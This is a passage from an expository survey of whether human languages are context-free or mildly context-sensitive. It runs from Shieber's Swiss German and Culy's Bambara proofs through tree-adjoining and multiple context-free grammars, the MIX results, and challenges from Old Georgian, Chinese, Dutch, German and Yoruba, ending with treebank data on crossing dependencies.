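A critic could say that the judgments are wrong. Shieber interviewed four native speakers separately on 62 clauses. The clauses varied in word order, depth and vocabulary, and he presented them in shuffled order. All four speakers used the Zürich dialect, one with some Bernese features. They agreed on the vast majority of the clauses, including all those in the tables above. Shieber admits that this was not a controlled experiment. Also, no grammatical clause in the paper contains more than one "d'chind" or more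 than one "em Hans", so the claim that larger numbers have to match is an extrapolation.

Cooper gives the clause about letting the children help Hans as grammatical and accepts the proof, but says that judgments on Zürich German are difficult to collect. Even lifelong residents of the area differ considerably, and people who never read or write the dialect are often unsure of their answers. Some refer the linguist to someone who "speaks the dialect better". Cooper also writes that only pronouns have a distinct accusative form. This affects Shieber's labels more than the proof, which depends only on a contrast between dative noun phrases, like "em Hans", and non-dative ones, like "d'chind".

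Swiss German allows many other word orders, including some without crossing. For example, "hälfed" can come straight after "em Hans" or at the end of the clause. Cooper lists seven acceptable orders for a clause meaning "that he wanted to be able to sing an aria". An additional construction invalidated the Mohawk argument, but these additional orders don't affect the Swiss German proof, because the intersection removes them. They would matter only if they let speakers accept mismatched cases in the order that the proof uses, and Shieber's speakers rejected mismatches in both crossing and non-crossing clauses. The proof also doesn't depend on who helps whom, since it uses only word counts.

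Someone could instead treat case as part of meaning, so that a wrong dative would be like a wrong number of digits in a sentence about pi. Shieber answers that the meaning of each verb would then have to predict the case of its object, and that no consistent difference in meaning separates verbs like "hälfe" from verbs like "laa". The speakers also called the bad clauses ungrammatical, not senseless. This reply seems convincing, because "em Hans" with "laa" stays wrong even though everyone can tell what the speaker means, whereas the supposed matching in the "respectively" sentences disappears once context makes the speaker's meaning clear.

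The claim that the number of verbs has no limit faces the same objection as the claim that clauses can nest to any depth. Speakers' judgments weaken once sentences go much beyond three levels, and if crossing had a fixed limit, the language could be context-free. Shieber replies that the same reasoning would make human languages regular, or even finite, so it doesn't help anyone defend context-free grammars.

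### Copied words in Bambara

*The Complexity of the Vocabulary of Bambara* (Culy, 1985), published in the same journal issue as Shieber's proof, gives a second proof based on words instead of clauses. Bambara is a Mande language of Mali and neighbouring countries. To say "whichever dog", its speakers put the noun on both sides of "o", as in "wulu o wulu". The two nouns must be the same, so "wulu o malo" (dog o rice) is impossible.

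Bambara speakers also combine a noun and a verb to name a person who does something. From "wulu" (dog) and "nyini" (search for) they make "wulunyinina", a dog searcher, and from "wulu" and "filè" (watch) they make "wulufilèla", a dog watcher. These are nouns too, so speakers can combine them with another verb in the same way. "Wulufilèlanyinina" is someone who searches for dog watchers, and "wulufilèlanyinina o wulufilèlanyinina" means "whoever searches for dog watchers". Culy's informants found the longer examples awkward but grammatical.

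For the proof, Culy intersects the vocabulary of Bambara with a regular language whose words consist of "wulu", one or more copies of "filèla", one or more copies of "nyinina", then "o", and then the same sequence again with possibly different numbers of repetitions. Of these words, only those with identical parts before and after "o" belong to Bambara. Replacing "filèla" with a and "nyinina" with b, and deleting the rest, leaves aᵐbⁿaᵐbⁿ, which is not context-free for the same reason as in Swiss German.

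Culy assigns the construction to the vocabulary because its tones do not follow the rules for separate neighbouring words. If this is right, a context-free grammar could still generate Bambara sentences as strings of categories such as noun and verb, with the actual words inserted afterwards. In *Are Languages Context-Sensitive in Their Syntax or in Their Morphology?*, Sangaré and Cecchetto (2026) rechecked the data, relying mainly on the judgments of one of them, who is a native speaker. They found the construction fully productive, even with longer nouns such as "black rice searcher". They also tested whether it behaves like a word, and found that Bambara speakers can't move a question word out of it, just as English speakers can't ask "what did you buy a washer?" to find out the first half of "dishwasher".

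That supports Culy's classification, but the boundary between words and phrases is not sharp. The repeated part can also be a noun with an adjective, as in "whichever big dog", which looks more like a phrase than a word. Sangaré and Cecchetto add that many linguists think a single system builds both words and sentences. On that view, it matters much less whether the copying is part of word formation or syntax.

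Shieber calls Culy's evidence independent, and the data are independent, since the languages, constructions and speakers all differ. But the two researchers knew each other's work. Culy thanks Shieber for help with the paper, and Shieber mentions that Culy had used a similar argument in 1983 to prove that an invented variety of Dutch would not be context-free.

In *The weak inadequacy of context-free phrase structure grammars*, Huybregts (1984) made an argument much closer to Shieber's, based on crossing clauses. Linguists usually cite it for Swiss German, although Sangaré and Cecchetto list it as a study of Dutch. They count it as independent of Shieber's argument, but if it concerns the same Swiss German construction, it confirms his case without adding another language. They also cite a 1991 paper by Miller that makes the same point for Swedish. All the syntactic evidence in this group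 therefore comes from Germanic languages, and the one non-Germanic case concerns word structure.

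## Mild context-sensitivity defined

Swiss German and Bambara show that context-free grammars are too weak for human language, but the next class in the Chomsky hierarchy, the context-sensitive languages, is far too large to describe what is special about human syntax. For some context-sensitive languages, every known recognition algorithm takes time that grows exponentially with the length of the string.

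Kobele argues in *The linguistic relevance of MCFLs* that the class of context-sensitive languages has almost no limits, because it contains a padded version of every recursively enumerable language. If a Turing machine for the language accepts a string w after t steps, the padded string is t zeros, then a 1, then w. The machine can reach at most t new tape cells in t steps, so a linear bounded automaton given the padded string has enough room to repeat the whole computation.

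It also contains a^(2ⁿ), the strings of a's whose length is a power of two (a, aa, aaaa and so on). Nothing in syntax resembles this. If English worked this way, the next longest sentence after one of 1,024 words would have 2,048, but English speakers can lengthen a sentence by a single word or clause.

### Joshi's conditions

In 1985, the computer scientist Aravind Joshi proposed a class with room for the crossing clauses but not for languages like these. Joshi, in *Mildly Context-Sensitive Grammars*, a later encyclopedia entry, lists four conditions that such a class should meet:

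1. It contains all the context-free languages, and others besides.
2. Its grammars capture nested dependencies and only certain limited kinds of crossing dependencies.
3. Its languages have constant growth, so the lengths of their strings never jump by arbitrarily large amounts.
4. A parser can process its languages in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the string.

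The second condition is the vaguest. Kobele interprets it as a limit on copies. A language may require any fixed number of copies of a string, but it may not let that number vary without limit, because the number of crossing patterns would then grow without limit too.

An infinite language has constant growth if there is a constant c such that, for every string in the language, the language also contains a longer string with at most c extra symbols. The language a^(2ⁿ) fails because each string is twice as long as the one before, so the gaps in length keep growing. The motivation for the condition is that speakers build expressions by combining smaller ones and adding a fixed amount of material. But a language can easily meet the condition for unrelated reasons. Kobele points out that a^(2ⁿ) followed by any number of b's has constant growth, since the b's fill the gaps.

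Mathematicians therefore often use a stronger condition, semilinearity, which depends only on how many times each symbol occurs in a string. For aⁿbⁿcⁿ, the counts are (0, 0, 0), (1, 1, 1), (2, 2, 2) and so on. These form a linear set, which consists of all the points reached from a starting point by adding finitely many fixed steps, each any number of times. Here the starting point is (0, 0, 0) and the only step is (1, 1, 1). A language is semilinear if its counts form a union of finitely many linear sets. For example, the counts for the language that contains both aⁿbⁿ and aⁿb²ⁿ form a union of two linear sets, one with the step (1, 1) and one with the step (1, 2).

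Equivalently, a language is semilinear if some regular language has exactly the same letter counts. For example, the regular language (abc)\*, which repeats abc any number of times, has the same counts as aⁿbⁿcⁿ. Rohit Parikh proved in the 1960s that every context-free language is semilinear. The language a^(2ⁿ) is not semilinear, because repeating a fixed step gives evenly spaced numbers, while the powers of two get further apart. Adding b's no longer fills these gaps, because the a's are counted separately.

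Even so, we can learn little about a single language from the fact that it is semilinear. Kobele shows that any language L of 0's and 1's can be hidden inside a semilinear one by putting 01 in front of every string in L, then adding every possible string of 0's and 1's with 10 in front. The added strings already have every count of 0's and 1's found in the first group, so the counts are the same whatever L is. Semilinearity is informative only when it holds for every language that a type of grammar can generate. In that case, the grammars' rules probably build strings by joining pieces together rather than by some operation like repeated doubling.

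Joshi describes his conditions as necessary ones that give only a rough characterization. "Mildly context-sensitive" therefore refers to a set of conditions that several language classes of different sizes meet. Wang and Steinert-Threlkeld (2023), in *Evaluating Transformer's Ability to Learn Mildly Context-Sensitive Languages*, note that no single grammar formalism generates the largest possible set of such languages. Most authors use the term to mean either the languages of tree-adjoining grammars or the larger class of multiple context-free languages.

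### How two strings produce a crossing dependency

The source of the extra power is easiest to see in a multiple context-free grammar. A context-free rule such as A → BC is usually read from the top down, with A replaced by B and C. It can also be read from the bottom up, to mean that if x is a B and y is a C, then xy is an A. The lecture notes *Mildly Context-Sensitive Languages* (2016) write this as A(xy) ← B(x), C(y), where the arrow means "if".

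In a context-free grammar, each category applies to one string at a time. In a multiple context-free grammar, a category can apply to a pair of strings, a triple or any other fixed number. The following grammar uses pairs, and ε stands for the empty string:

P(ε, ε)  
P(bx, dy) ← P(x, y)  
Q(x, y) ← P(x, y)  
Q(ax, cy) ← Q(x, y)  
S(xy) ← Q(x, y)

It generates aᵐbⁿcᵐdⁿ (with m and n possibly zero), the language at the end of the Swiss German proof. This is how it derives aabccd:

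| Step | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | P(ε, ε) | P(ε, ε) |
| 2 | P(bx, dy) ← P(x, y) | P(b, d) |
| 3 | Q(x, y) ← P(x, y) | Q(b, d) |
| 4 | Q(ax, cy) ← Q(x, y) | Q(ab, cd) |
| 5 | Q(ax, cy) ← Q(x, y) | Q(aab, ccd) |
| 6 | S(xy) ← Q(x, y) | S(aabccd) |

Steps 4 and 5 each add an a to the left end of the first string and a c to the left end of the second, so the number of a's always equals the number of c's. Because each new pair is placed before the earlier a's and c's, the a's and their matching c's are in the same order, and their dependencies cross. The two strings stay separate until the last step.

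A context-free grammar can't do this because it has only one string to extend. It can add a matched pair of symbols at the string's two ends, so every new pair encloses the older ones. Two strings have four ends, and the choice of ends determines the pattern. If the fourth rule were Q(ax, yc) ← Q(x, y), each new c would go on the right end of the second string, and the same steps would give aabdcc, in which all the dependencies are nested.

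Each variable can occur at most once on the left of the arrow. Without this restriction, the rules S(a) and S(xx) ← S(x) would double a string at every step and generate a^(2ⁿ). The restriction ensures that a rule only rearranges the strings it receives and adds a fixed number of symbols, and that every language the grammars generate is semilinear.

### Tree-adjoining and combinatory categorial grammars

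Joshi and two colleagues had introduced tree-adjoining grammars in 1975, and he based the conditions on the properties of these grammars. A tree-adjoining grammar starts from a finite set of small trees. Some of them, the auxiliary trees, have a special leaf called the foot, which usually has the same label as the root. The main operation, adjunction, cuts a tree at an inner node, inserts an auxiliary tree there, and attaches the cut-off part at the foot.

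In a tree for "what John ate", the clause "John ate" has its own node. An auxiliary tree for "does Mary think", with its foot after "think", can adjoin at that node to give "what does Mary think John ate". "What" and "ate" depend on each other and start in the same small tree. Adjunction moves them apart, and further adjunctions can move them any distance apart. For Joshi, the main idea of the formalism is that the grammar states each dependency locally and the distance comes from how the trees combine.

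Adjunction also involves pairs of strings, because an auxiliary tree puts one string to the left of whatever hangs from its foot and another to the right. *Tree-Adjoining Grammars and Related Formalisms* (2016), from the same lecture course, gives a grammar for aⁿbⁿcⁿdⁿ with a single auxiliary tree, whose leaves are a, b, the foot, c and d. An inner node covers the b, the foot and the c. The first adjunction gives abcd. Adjoining the tree again at that inner node puts a new a and b between the old a and b, and a new c and d between the old c and d, which gives aabbccdd.

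Combinatory categorial grammar, developed by Mark Steedman, puts nearly all grammatical information into the words. An expression of category X/Y combines with a Y on its right to form an X, and an expression of category X\Y combines with a Y on its left to form an X. English "ate" has the category (S\NP)/NP, so it takes an object on its right and then a subject on its left to form a sentence. Grammars that combine words only in this way generate just the context-free languages. Combinatory categorial grammar gets its extra power from composition, which lets two words combine before either has all its arguments.

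The three verbs in the Swiss German clause "we let the children help Hans paint the house" could have these categories, where ACC and DAT are noun phrases in the accusative and dative:

lönd (let): ((S\NP)\ACC)/VP  
hälfe (help): (VP\DAT)/VP  
aastriiche (paint): VP\ACC

Composition joins them into one long verb with the category (((S\NP)\ACC)\DAT)\ACC. This category works like a stack of missing arguments, which the verb takes from the left, starting with the nearest. It first takes the house, the object of "paint", then Hans, the dative object of "help", then the children, the accusative object of "let", and finally the subject "we". Every verb gets its own object in the right case, although the dependencies cross.

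K. Vijay-Shanker and David Weir proved in 1994 that tree-adjoining and categorial grammars generate the same string languages, although the two look very different. Head grammars and linear indexed grammars also generate the same languages. Joshi and his two colleagues had argued in 1991 that this convergence was a sign of "getting a handle on some fundamental properties" of language. *Mildly Context-Sensitive Languages* is more cautious, because the version of categorial grammar in the proof seems artificial. That version omits some of the operations Steedman uses and allows dictionary entries for the empty string. *Strong Equivalence of TAG and CCG* (2022) removes part of that objection by showing that tree-adjoining and categorial grammars also generate essentially the same trees, even without empty entries.

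### Multiple context-free and minimalist grammars

Tree-adjoining grammars correspond to multiple context-free grammars with at most two strings per category and a restriction on how rules combine pairs of strings. A rule can place two pairs side by side or put one inside the other, but it can't interleave them. From the pairs (x₁, x₂) and (y₁, y₂), a rule can form x₁y₁y₂x₂ but not x₁y₁x₂y₂. The Swiss German grammar above meets this restriction because none of its rules combines two pairs.

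Multiple context-free grammars in general can interleave strings and use more than two of them. Hiroyuki Seki and colleagues defined these grammars in a 1991 paper. Vijay-Shanker, Weir and Joshi had independently developed nearly the same formalism, which they called linear context-free rewriting systems.

Minimalist grammars generate exactly the same languages as multiple context-free grammars, as Jens Michaelis and Henk Harkema proved in 2001. Edward Stabler defined minimalist grammars in 1997 to make Chomsky's more recent theory of syntax precise. They build sentences with two operations: merge, which combines two expressions, and move, which takes a phrase out of an expression and puts it at the front. To build "what John ate", the grammar first merges "ate" with its object "what". Because "what" still has to move, the grammar keeps it separate, as in the pair (ate, what). Merging "John"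 gives (John ate, what), and move then gives "what John ate". Only a limited number of phrases can be kept separate at the same time, so a multiple context-free grammar can represent them as separate strings.

Many other formalisms, including some graph grammars and tree-processing machines, also generate this larger class. If such convergence is evidence that a class is natural, the evidence is at least as good for the multiple context-free languages as for the tree-adjoining languages. However, convergence can't show which class human languages belong to.

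All these grammars can be parsed in polynomial time, but the exponent grows. The standard method tries every way of dividing a sentence into the pieces that a rule combines. A context-free rule with two parts involves three positions in the sentence: the start, the boundary between the parts, and the end. Parsing therefore takes time proportional to n³ for a sentence of n words. Wrapping one pair of strings around another involves six positions, so parsing a tree-adjoining grammar takes time proportional to n⁶. For a 20-word sentence, that means 8,000 combinations for the context-free grammar and 64 million for the tree-adjoining grammar. A multiple context-free grammar with up to m strings per category and up to r categories on the right of a rule takes time proportional to n raised to the power m(r + 1).

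In 1998, Sanguthevar Rajasekaran and Shibu Yooseph used fast matrix multiplication to parse tree-adjoining grammars faster, in about n^4.76 steps. *Parsing Linear Context-Free Rewriting Systems with Fast Matrix Multiplication* (2015) points out that this bound also applies to the languages of the three equivalent formalisms.

These figures assume a fixed grammar and measure only how parsing time grows with sentence length. *On the Complexity of CCG Parsing* (2017) proves that when the size of the grammar also counts, parsing Vijay-Shanker and Weir's version of categorial grammar takes exponential time in the worst case. Tree-adjoining grammars can still be parsed in polynomial time. So if Joshi's polynomial parsing condition applies to grammars rather than languages, one formalism can meet it while another that generates the same strings does not.

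### The sub-hierarchy

The tree-adjoining languages strictly include the context-free languages, and the multiple context-free languages strictly include the tree-adjoining languages. Wang and Steinert-Threlkeld use this sub-hierarchy to choose the languages on which they train neural networks. The table lists each language with the smallest of these classes that contains it.

| Language | Smallest class | How a multiple context-free grammar can generate it |
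|---|---|---|
| ww | Tree-adjoining | Carry two strings and add the same letter to both |
| aⁿbⁿcⁿ | Tree-adjoining | A(axb, cy) ← A(x, y) |
| www | Multiple context-free | Carry three strings and add the same letter to all of them |
| aⁿbⁿcⁿdⁿeⁿ | Multiple context-free | A(axb, cyd, ez) ← A(x, y, z) |
| MIX: equally many a's, b's and c's in any order | Multiple context-free | Carry two strings and allow interleaving |
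| a^(2ⁿ) | None of them, though it is context-sensitive | Impossible without using a variable twice |

The rows for aⁿbⁿcⁿ and aⁿbⁿcⁿdⁿeⁿ follow a pattern. A pair of strings has four ends, so one rule can keep up to four blocks of letters equal, but a fifth block needs a third string. MIX doesn't fit this pattern. It needs only two strings, but tree-adjoining grammars can't generate it because they don't allow interleaving.

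### The problem of MIX

MIX is an extreme version of free word order. If a, b and c stood for three kinds of words that belong together in a clause, the words of all the clauses could be shuffled together in any way. The linguist Emmon Bach, who used MIX in a 1981 exercise, thought no human language has complete freedom of this kind, because some phrases act as boundaries that words don't cross.

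Joshi meant mild context-sensitivity to exclude MIX, the language of strings with equal numbers of a's, b's and c's in any order. In 1985, he conjectured that tree-adjoining grammars can't generate MIX, but added that the proof was "not in hand yet". In 1991, he and his colleagues suggested that MIX's crossing dependencies were not of the limited kind that mild context-sensitivity allows, but they described the conjecture as a very difficult problem. The usual method of proof, intersecting the language with a regular language, doesn't help because it can reduce MIX to aⁿbⁿcⁿ, which tree-adjoining grammars can generate even though context-free grammars can't.

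Sylvain Salvati proved in 2011 that MIX is a multiple context-free language, which was a surprise. His proof, published in 2015 in *MIX is a 2-MCFL*, uses a related language called O₂, whose strings over the letters a, A, b and B contain as many a's as A's and as many b's as B's. If these letters are steps east, west, north and south, a string belongs to O₂ exactly when the walk ends where it started. The grammar derives pairs of strings that together form such a closed walk. The hard part is showing that every long pair can be divided into shorter pairs that also form closed walks. Salvati did this with a theorem about Jordan curves, which are closed curves that don't cross themselves. The result carries over to MIX because a string is in MIX exactly when replacing every c with AB gives a string in O₂.

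A year later, Kanazawa and Salvati (2012), in *MIX Is Not a Tree-Adjoining Language*, proved Joshi's conjecture. They used head grammars, which generate the same languages and have simpler rules. The proof has three steps:

1. Suppose that a head grammar generates MIX. Any two pairs of strings with the same category are interchangeable, so they must have the same imbalance, meaning the same surplus of a's over c's and of b's over c's. The grammar has finitely many categories, so there is some number n that the imbalance never exceeds in any derivation.
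2. The limit can always be reduced to 2. Take a string in MIX and repeat each letter n times. The longer string is also in MIX, so it can be built from pieces with an imbalance of at most n. Shift the edges of the pieces so that they never cut through a block of n equal letters. The imbalances are now multiples of n, and none exceeds 2n. Shrinking each block back to one letter leaves imbalances of at most 2.
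3. The string a⁵b¹⁴a¹⁹c²⁹b¹⁵a⁵ contains 29 of each letter, but it can't be built from pieces with such small imbalances. No head grammar for MIX can therefore exist.

A computer program first checked the last step, and the paper also includes a proof by hand. In a talk about the result, Kanazawa and Salvati said they believed no shorter string would work. They also left open whether grammars that carry more than two strings, but never interleave them, can generate MIX.

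Nederhof (2016), in *A short proof that O2 is an MCFL*, proved Salvati's result with less reliance on two-dimensional geometry, hoping to extend the proof to languages with more letters. *The word problem of Z^n is a multiple context-free language* (2017) then proved the result for any number of pairs of opposite letters, which also covers the versions of MIX with more than three letters. So if the words in each sentence of a context-free language could be reordered freely, some multiple context-free grammar would still generate the resulting language.

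Kanazawa and Salvati conclude that linguists must either stop equating mild context-sensitivity with the multiple context-free languages or accept MIX as a case of limited crossing. Tree-adjoining grammars are closer to what Joshi intended, but that favors them only if they can also generate every construction found in human languages. Anyone who needs the larger class of multiple context-free languages will need another explanation for why no known language has word order as free as MIX's.

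## Disputes over the mildly context-sensitive bound

One well-documented construction could refute the hypothesis that all human languages are mildly context-sensitive. Linguists writing in 2026 still use the label as the standard description, but Wang and Steinert-Threlkeld called the matter an open question in 2023 because the published challenges remain controversial. The challenges mostly target the multiple context-free languages, the larger of the two classes usually called mildly context-sensitive. These languages are all semilinear, meaning that their symbol counts grow by fixed steps, so a human language whose counts grow in any other way would lie outside the class.

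### Stacked cases in Old Georgian

In Old Georgian, a noun that modifies another noun could carry the other noun's case ending as well as its own. Linguists call this *Suffixaufnahme*, German for "taking up of suffixes". The phrase "all the blood of the house of Saul" contains these three nouns:

| sisxl-i | saxl-isa-j | Saul-is-isa-j |
|---|---|---|
| blood-NOM | house-GEN-NOM | Saul-GEN-GEN-NOM |

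"House" is in the genitive because the blood belongs to it, and it also takes the nominative marker of "blood". "Saul" takes its own genitive marker, then the genitive marker of "house", then the nominative marker of "blood".

*Semilinearity as a Syntactic Invariant?* (Michaelis and Kracht, 1997) follows an analysis by the linguist Winfried Boeder and extends the pattern to chains of any length. The first noun has no genitive suffix, the second has one, the third has two, and so on. A chain of k nouns can therefore have up to 0 + 1 + … + (k − 1) = k(k − 1)/2 genitive suffixes.

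In a semilinear language, the maximum number of genitives can't grow quadratically with the number of nouns. Suppose the counts of nouns and genitives formed finitely many linear sets. If one of the fixed steps added genitives but no nouns, repeating it would eventually exceed the maximum number of genitives for that number of nouns. So every step that adds genitives must also add at least one noun, which means the genitives can grow only in proportion to the nouns. But k(k − 1)/2 outgrows every fixed multiple of k. The argument holds even if speakers often left suffixes out, because it requires only that some sentences reach the maximum.

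The proof treats the genitive suffix as a separate symbol. If the symbols were whole words, unlimited stacking of the suffix would require an infinite alphabet, and a formal language must have a finite one.

Bhatt and Joshi (2004), in *Semilinearity is a syntactic invariant*, disputed the extrapolation. Luo (2023), in *Semilinearity in Old Georgian*, a set of course slides, summarizes their two objections. First, Boeder described two kinds of stacking, and the texts don't fully attest the combination that the proof needs. On a more cautious reading, only the last noun accumulates genitives, while each noun between the first and the last has just one. Second, Old Georgian tended to drop one of two identical neighbouring endings, and no known text has three genitives on one noun. If two was the limit, the total again grows only in proportion to the number of nouns. Both readings happen to give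 the same totals:

| Nouns in the chain | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genitives with full stacking, k(k − 1)/2 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 10 | 45 |
| Genitives on either cautious reading, 2k − 3 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 17 |

The readings first differ at four nouns, so the phrase about Saul can't decide between them.

Luo reports that dropping the ending was obligatory in plurals, but this may be too strong. In *Suffixaufnahme*, Kracht quotes an example that the linguist Franz Bopp presented in 1842, "qeli-ta mocikul-ta-ta" (through the hands of the apostles), in which the plural ending appears twice.

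Shallow stacking was common in Old Georgian. According to Universal Dependencies' *Treebank Statistics*, 11% of the nouns and 19% of the proper names in an annotated collection of Old Georgian texts carry a stacked genitive. But there is no evidence of deep stacking, and there are no native speakers left to ask. Michaelis and Kracht themselves know of no other language with unlimited stacking of this kind. Some Australian languages stack up to four cases, but a fixed limit is compatible with semilinearity. The case against the hypothesis therefore depends on Old Georgian alone, and on deeper stacking than its texts contain.

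Even if the proof is right, Old Georgian would not be hard to process. Kracht cites a result he proved with Christian Ebert that a Turing machine can parse languages with full case stacking and completely free word order in time proportional to n^1.5 log n. This is faster than the best known method for context-free languages in general. The parser has little to search for because the stacked endings show exactly which noun belongs to which.

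### Chinese number names and Dutch coordination

*Chinese Number-Names, Tree Adjoining Languages, and Mild Context-Sensitivity* (Radzinski, 1991) considers number names built from "wu" (five) and "zhao" (trillion). "Wu zhao zhao wu zhao" is well-formed and means five trillion trillion and five trillion, but "wu zhao wu zhao zhao" is not well-formed. Each group consists of "wu" followed by one or more occurrences of "zhao", and must contain fewer of them than the group before it. A name with m groups therefore needs at least 1 + 2 + … + m = m(m + 1)/2 occurrences of "zhao".

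Zwicky's English zillions follow the same pattern, but he had used them only to argue against context-free grammars. Radzinski proved that multiple context-free grammars can't generate the pattern either. Michaelis and Kracht add that it isn't semilinear, by much the same argument as for Old Georgian, with a minimum in place of a maximum.

Pullum and Gazdar's reply to Zwicky, that the ordering rule may belong to arithmetic, applies here too. Radzinski recognized that number names might come from an interface between language and a separate mathematical ability, and that a result about them doesn't automatically extend to all of Chinese. For example, a string that isn't the name of any number might still be acceptable as a list of two numbers.

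A Dutch argument avoids arithmetic. Alexis Manaster-Ramer and, more formally, Annius Groenink combined crossing clauses with "and":

| dat | Jan Piet Marie Fred | hoorde leren uitnodigen | en | zag leren omhelzen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| that | Jan Piet Marie Fred | heard teach invite | and | saw teach embrace |

In this clause, Jan hears Piet teaching Marie to invite Fred, and sees Piet teaching Marie to embrace Fred. Both groups of verbs share the same nouns, so adding a noun means adding a "leren" to every group. The number of nouns and the number of groups can both grow without limit, and the number of verbs depends on their product, so the language of such clauses isn't semilinear.

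But speakers can leave out some of the nouns, and they can add others without adding verbs by joining them with "and". Manaster-Ramer pointed out both possibilities, and Michaelis and Kracht think together they make the argument very uncertain. The argument needs each group of verbs to match the nouns exactly, and Dutch coordination seems looser than that.

### Free word order in German

German speakers can also move the noun phrases of an embedded clause in among those of the main clause, which linguists call scrambling. Becker, Joshi and Rambow argued in *Long-Distance Scrambling and Tree Adjoining Grammars* (1991) that tree-adjoining grammars can't handle it. Their work made this clause well known:

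| dass | des Verbrechens | der Detektiv | den Verdächtigen | dem Klienten | zu überführen | versprochen hat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| that | the crime-GEN | the detective-NOM | the suspect-ACC | the client-DAT | to convict | promised has |

It means "that the detective has promised the client to convict the suspect of the crime". The crime and the suspect go with "convict", while the detective and the client go with "promised". The embedded clause is therefore split into three pieces by the detective and the client.

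With more clauses and more nouns, scrambling could break an embedded clause into any number of pieces, but a multiple context-free grammar allows only a fixed number of separate strings per category. *The Derivational Generative Power of Formal Systems* (Becker, Rambow and Niv, 1992) concluded that no such grammar can generate every scrambled order if it introduces each verb together with its own nouns.

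That condition matters because mildly context-sensitive grammars can generate the strings alone. If there are two cases and each verb takes one object, the scrambled clauses consist of nouns in any order, followed by as many verbs governing each case as there are nouns in that case. Salvati's grammar for O₂, the language of closed walks, can be restricted to generate exactly these strings. Michaelis and Kracht note that even the more powerful formalism Rambow proposed for scrambling generates only semilinear languages. Scrambling therefore challenges the structures that mildly context-sensitive grammars assign, not their weak generative capacity.

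Joshi, Becker and Rambow later questioned that challenge in *Complexity of Scrambling* (2000). They found that a restricted grammar related to tree-adjoining grammar can build every scrambled order, with the right structure, up to two levels of embedding. Beyond that depth it misses some orders, and speakers' judgments also become uncertain. Linguists attribute the limit on center-embedding to memory, since the simplest grammar that covers shallow nesting also covers deep nesting. The limit on scrambling could instead come from the grammar itself, because a natural grammar covers the shallow cases but not all the deep ones. Linguists can't determine from judgments about deep scrambling whether memory or grammar is responsible.

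### Copies inside copies in Yoruba

Kobele found a different kind of challenge in Yoruba, a language of Nigeria. Its speakers can turn a sentence into a noun phrase by copying the verb phrase:

| Rira | adie | ti | Jimo | ra | adie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| buying | chicken | that | Jimo | buy | chicken |

This means roughly "the way Jimo bought the chicken". The two verb phrases have to match, so speakers reject "buying something that Jimo buy chicken". The copied part can be long, with a series of verbs ("buy chicken cook eat") or a relative clause ("buy chicken that is dumb"), but the copy must still be exact.

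One level of copying fits within the mildly context-sensitive class because it resembles the formal language ww. It also strengthens the case against context-free grammars, since the copied material is a phrase rather than a word and the copying occurs in a non-Germanic language.

The difficulty arises if a copied verb phrase can contain a noun phrase that was itself made by copying, because each level of embedding then doubles the material. Kobele used a regular language to select suitable sentences, then deleted every word except "adie" (chicken). This left a set of strings whose lengths are powers of two, which no multiple context-free grammar can generate.

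However, Kobele reports that speakers accept no sentence with even one copy inside another. He compares this to English "war or no war, I'm joining the army". In principle, one could put that whole sentence into "claim that … or no claim that …", but the result is barely intelligible. This makes the extrapolation for Yoruba weaker than the one for nested clauses, since English speakers readily accept one clause inside another and find deeper nesting increasingly difficult.

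If recursive copying is real, Kobele's suggested next class is the parallel multiple context-free languages, whose grammars may use a variable more than once. The same freedom would cover Old Georgian. With N for a noun, a grammar can carry the phrase built so far together with the current stack of genitives:

P(N NOM, GEN)  
P(x N y NOM, y GEN) ← P(x, y)

The second rule uses y twice, once to mark the new noun and once to keep the stack for the next one. Its first application gives N NOM N GEN NOM, and its second adds N GEN GEN NOM. A similar grammar can generate the Chinese number names by keeping the current row of trillions. Grammars of this type can still be parsed in polynomial time, but they can also generate a^(2ⁿ), so accepting them means giving up the constant growth that Joshi required.

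### How often dependencies cross in real text

Other evidence suggests that the class is larger than it needs to be. A treebank is a collection of sentences whose structure linguists have annotated, often by linking each word to the word it depends on. A word and everything that depends on it, directly or indirectly, form a group. In a sentence without crossing, every group is an unbroken stretch of words. The gap degree of a sentence is the largest number of interruptions in any of its groups. A sentence is well-nested if no two separate groups interleave in the pattern x y x y.

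Context-free grammars produce structures with gap degree 0, tree-adjoining grammars produce well-nested structures with gap degree at most 1, and multiple context-free grammars allow any fixed gap degree, with or without interleaving. The Dutch and Swiss German crossing clauses have gap degree 1 however many verbs they contain, because each verb's group consists of one block of nouns and one block of verbs.

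Kuhlmann and Nivre (2006), in *Mildly Non-Projective Dependency Structures*, measured a Danish and a Czech treebank:

| | Danish | Czech |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences | 4,393 | 73,088 |
| Gap degree 0 | 84.95% | 76.85% |
| Gap degree 1 | 14.89% | 22.72% |
| Gap degree 2 or more | 0.16% | 0.43% |
| Well-nested | 99.89% | 99.89% |

Interruptions are common, but more than 99% of the sentences fit the limits of tree-adjoining grammar. German sentences exceed those limits slightly more often. In *Characterizing Discontinuity in Constituent Treebanks* (2011), Maier and Lichte found interrupted phrases in nearly 30% of the sentences in two German newspaper treebanks, and a phrase with two interruptions in about 3%.

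*Are Crossing Dependencies Really Scarce?* (Ferrer-i-Cancho, Gómez-Rodríguez and Esteban, 2018) compared real sentences with several random baselines and found far fewer crossings than the shapes of the sentences' trees would lead one to expect. Tree shape alone therefore doesn't explain why crossings are rare.

Treebanks can't establish an upper bound, just as Karlsson's corpus couldn't establish a maximum depth of nesting. The percentages also depend on annotators' decisions, such as whether an auxiliary or a main verb heads the clause. Still, the treebank data make theories that let grammars freely use ten or twenty separate strings per category less attractive, because something else would have to explain why writers almost never need more than two or three.

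### Trees instead of strings

Membership in a string class is also a poor guide to which rules are natural. A two-state automaton can check whether a sentence has an even number of words, but no known language has such a rule. Some linguists have therefore stopped looking for a better upper bound on the strings and now ask how complex the rules are when they apply to trees. Both this work and the search for the right mildly context-sensitive class continue.

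It began with phonology, the study of sound patterns. The sound patterns of words are almost all regular, and most fall into much smaller, "subregular" classes. In one of these, the tier-based strictly local class, a recognizer ignores all symbols except a chosen few and checks only neighbours among those that remain. In Samala, a Chumash language of California, the s-like sounds in a word must all be "s" or all be "sh". Ignoring every other sound turns this long-distance rule into a ban on "s" next to "sh".

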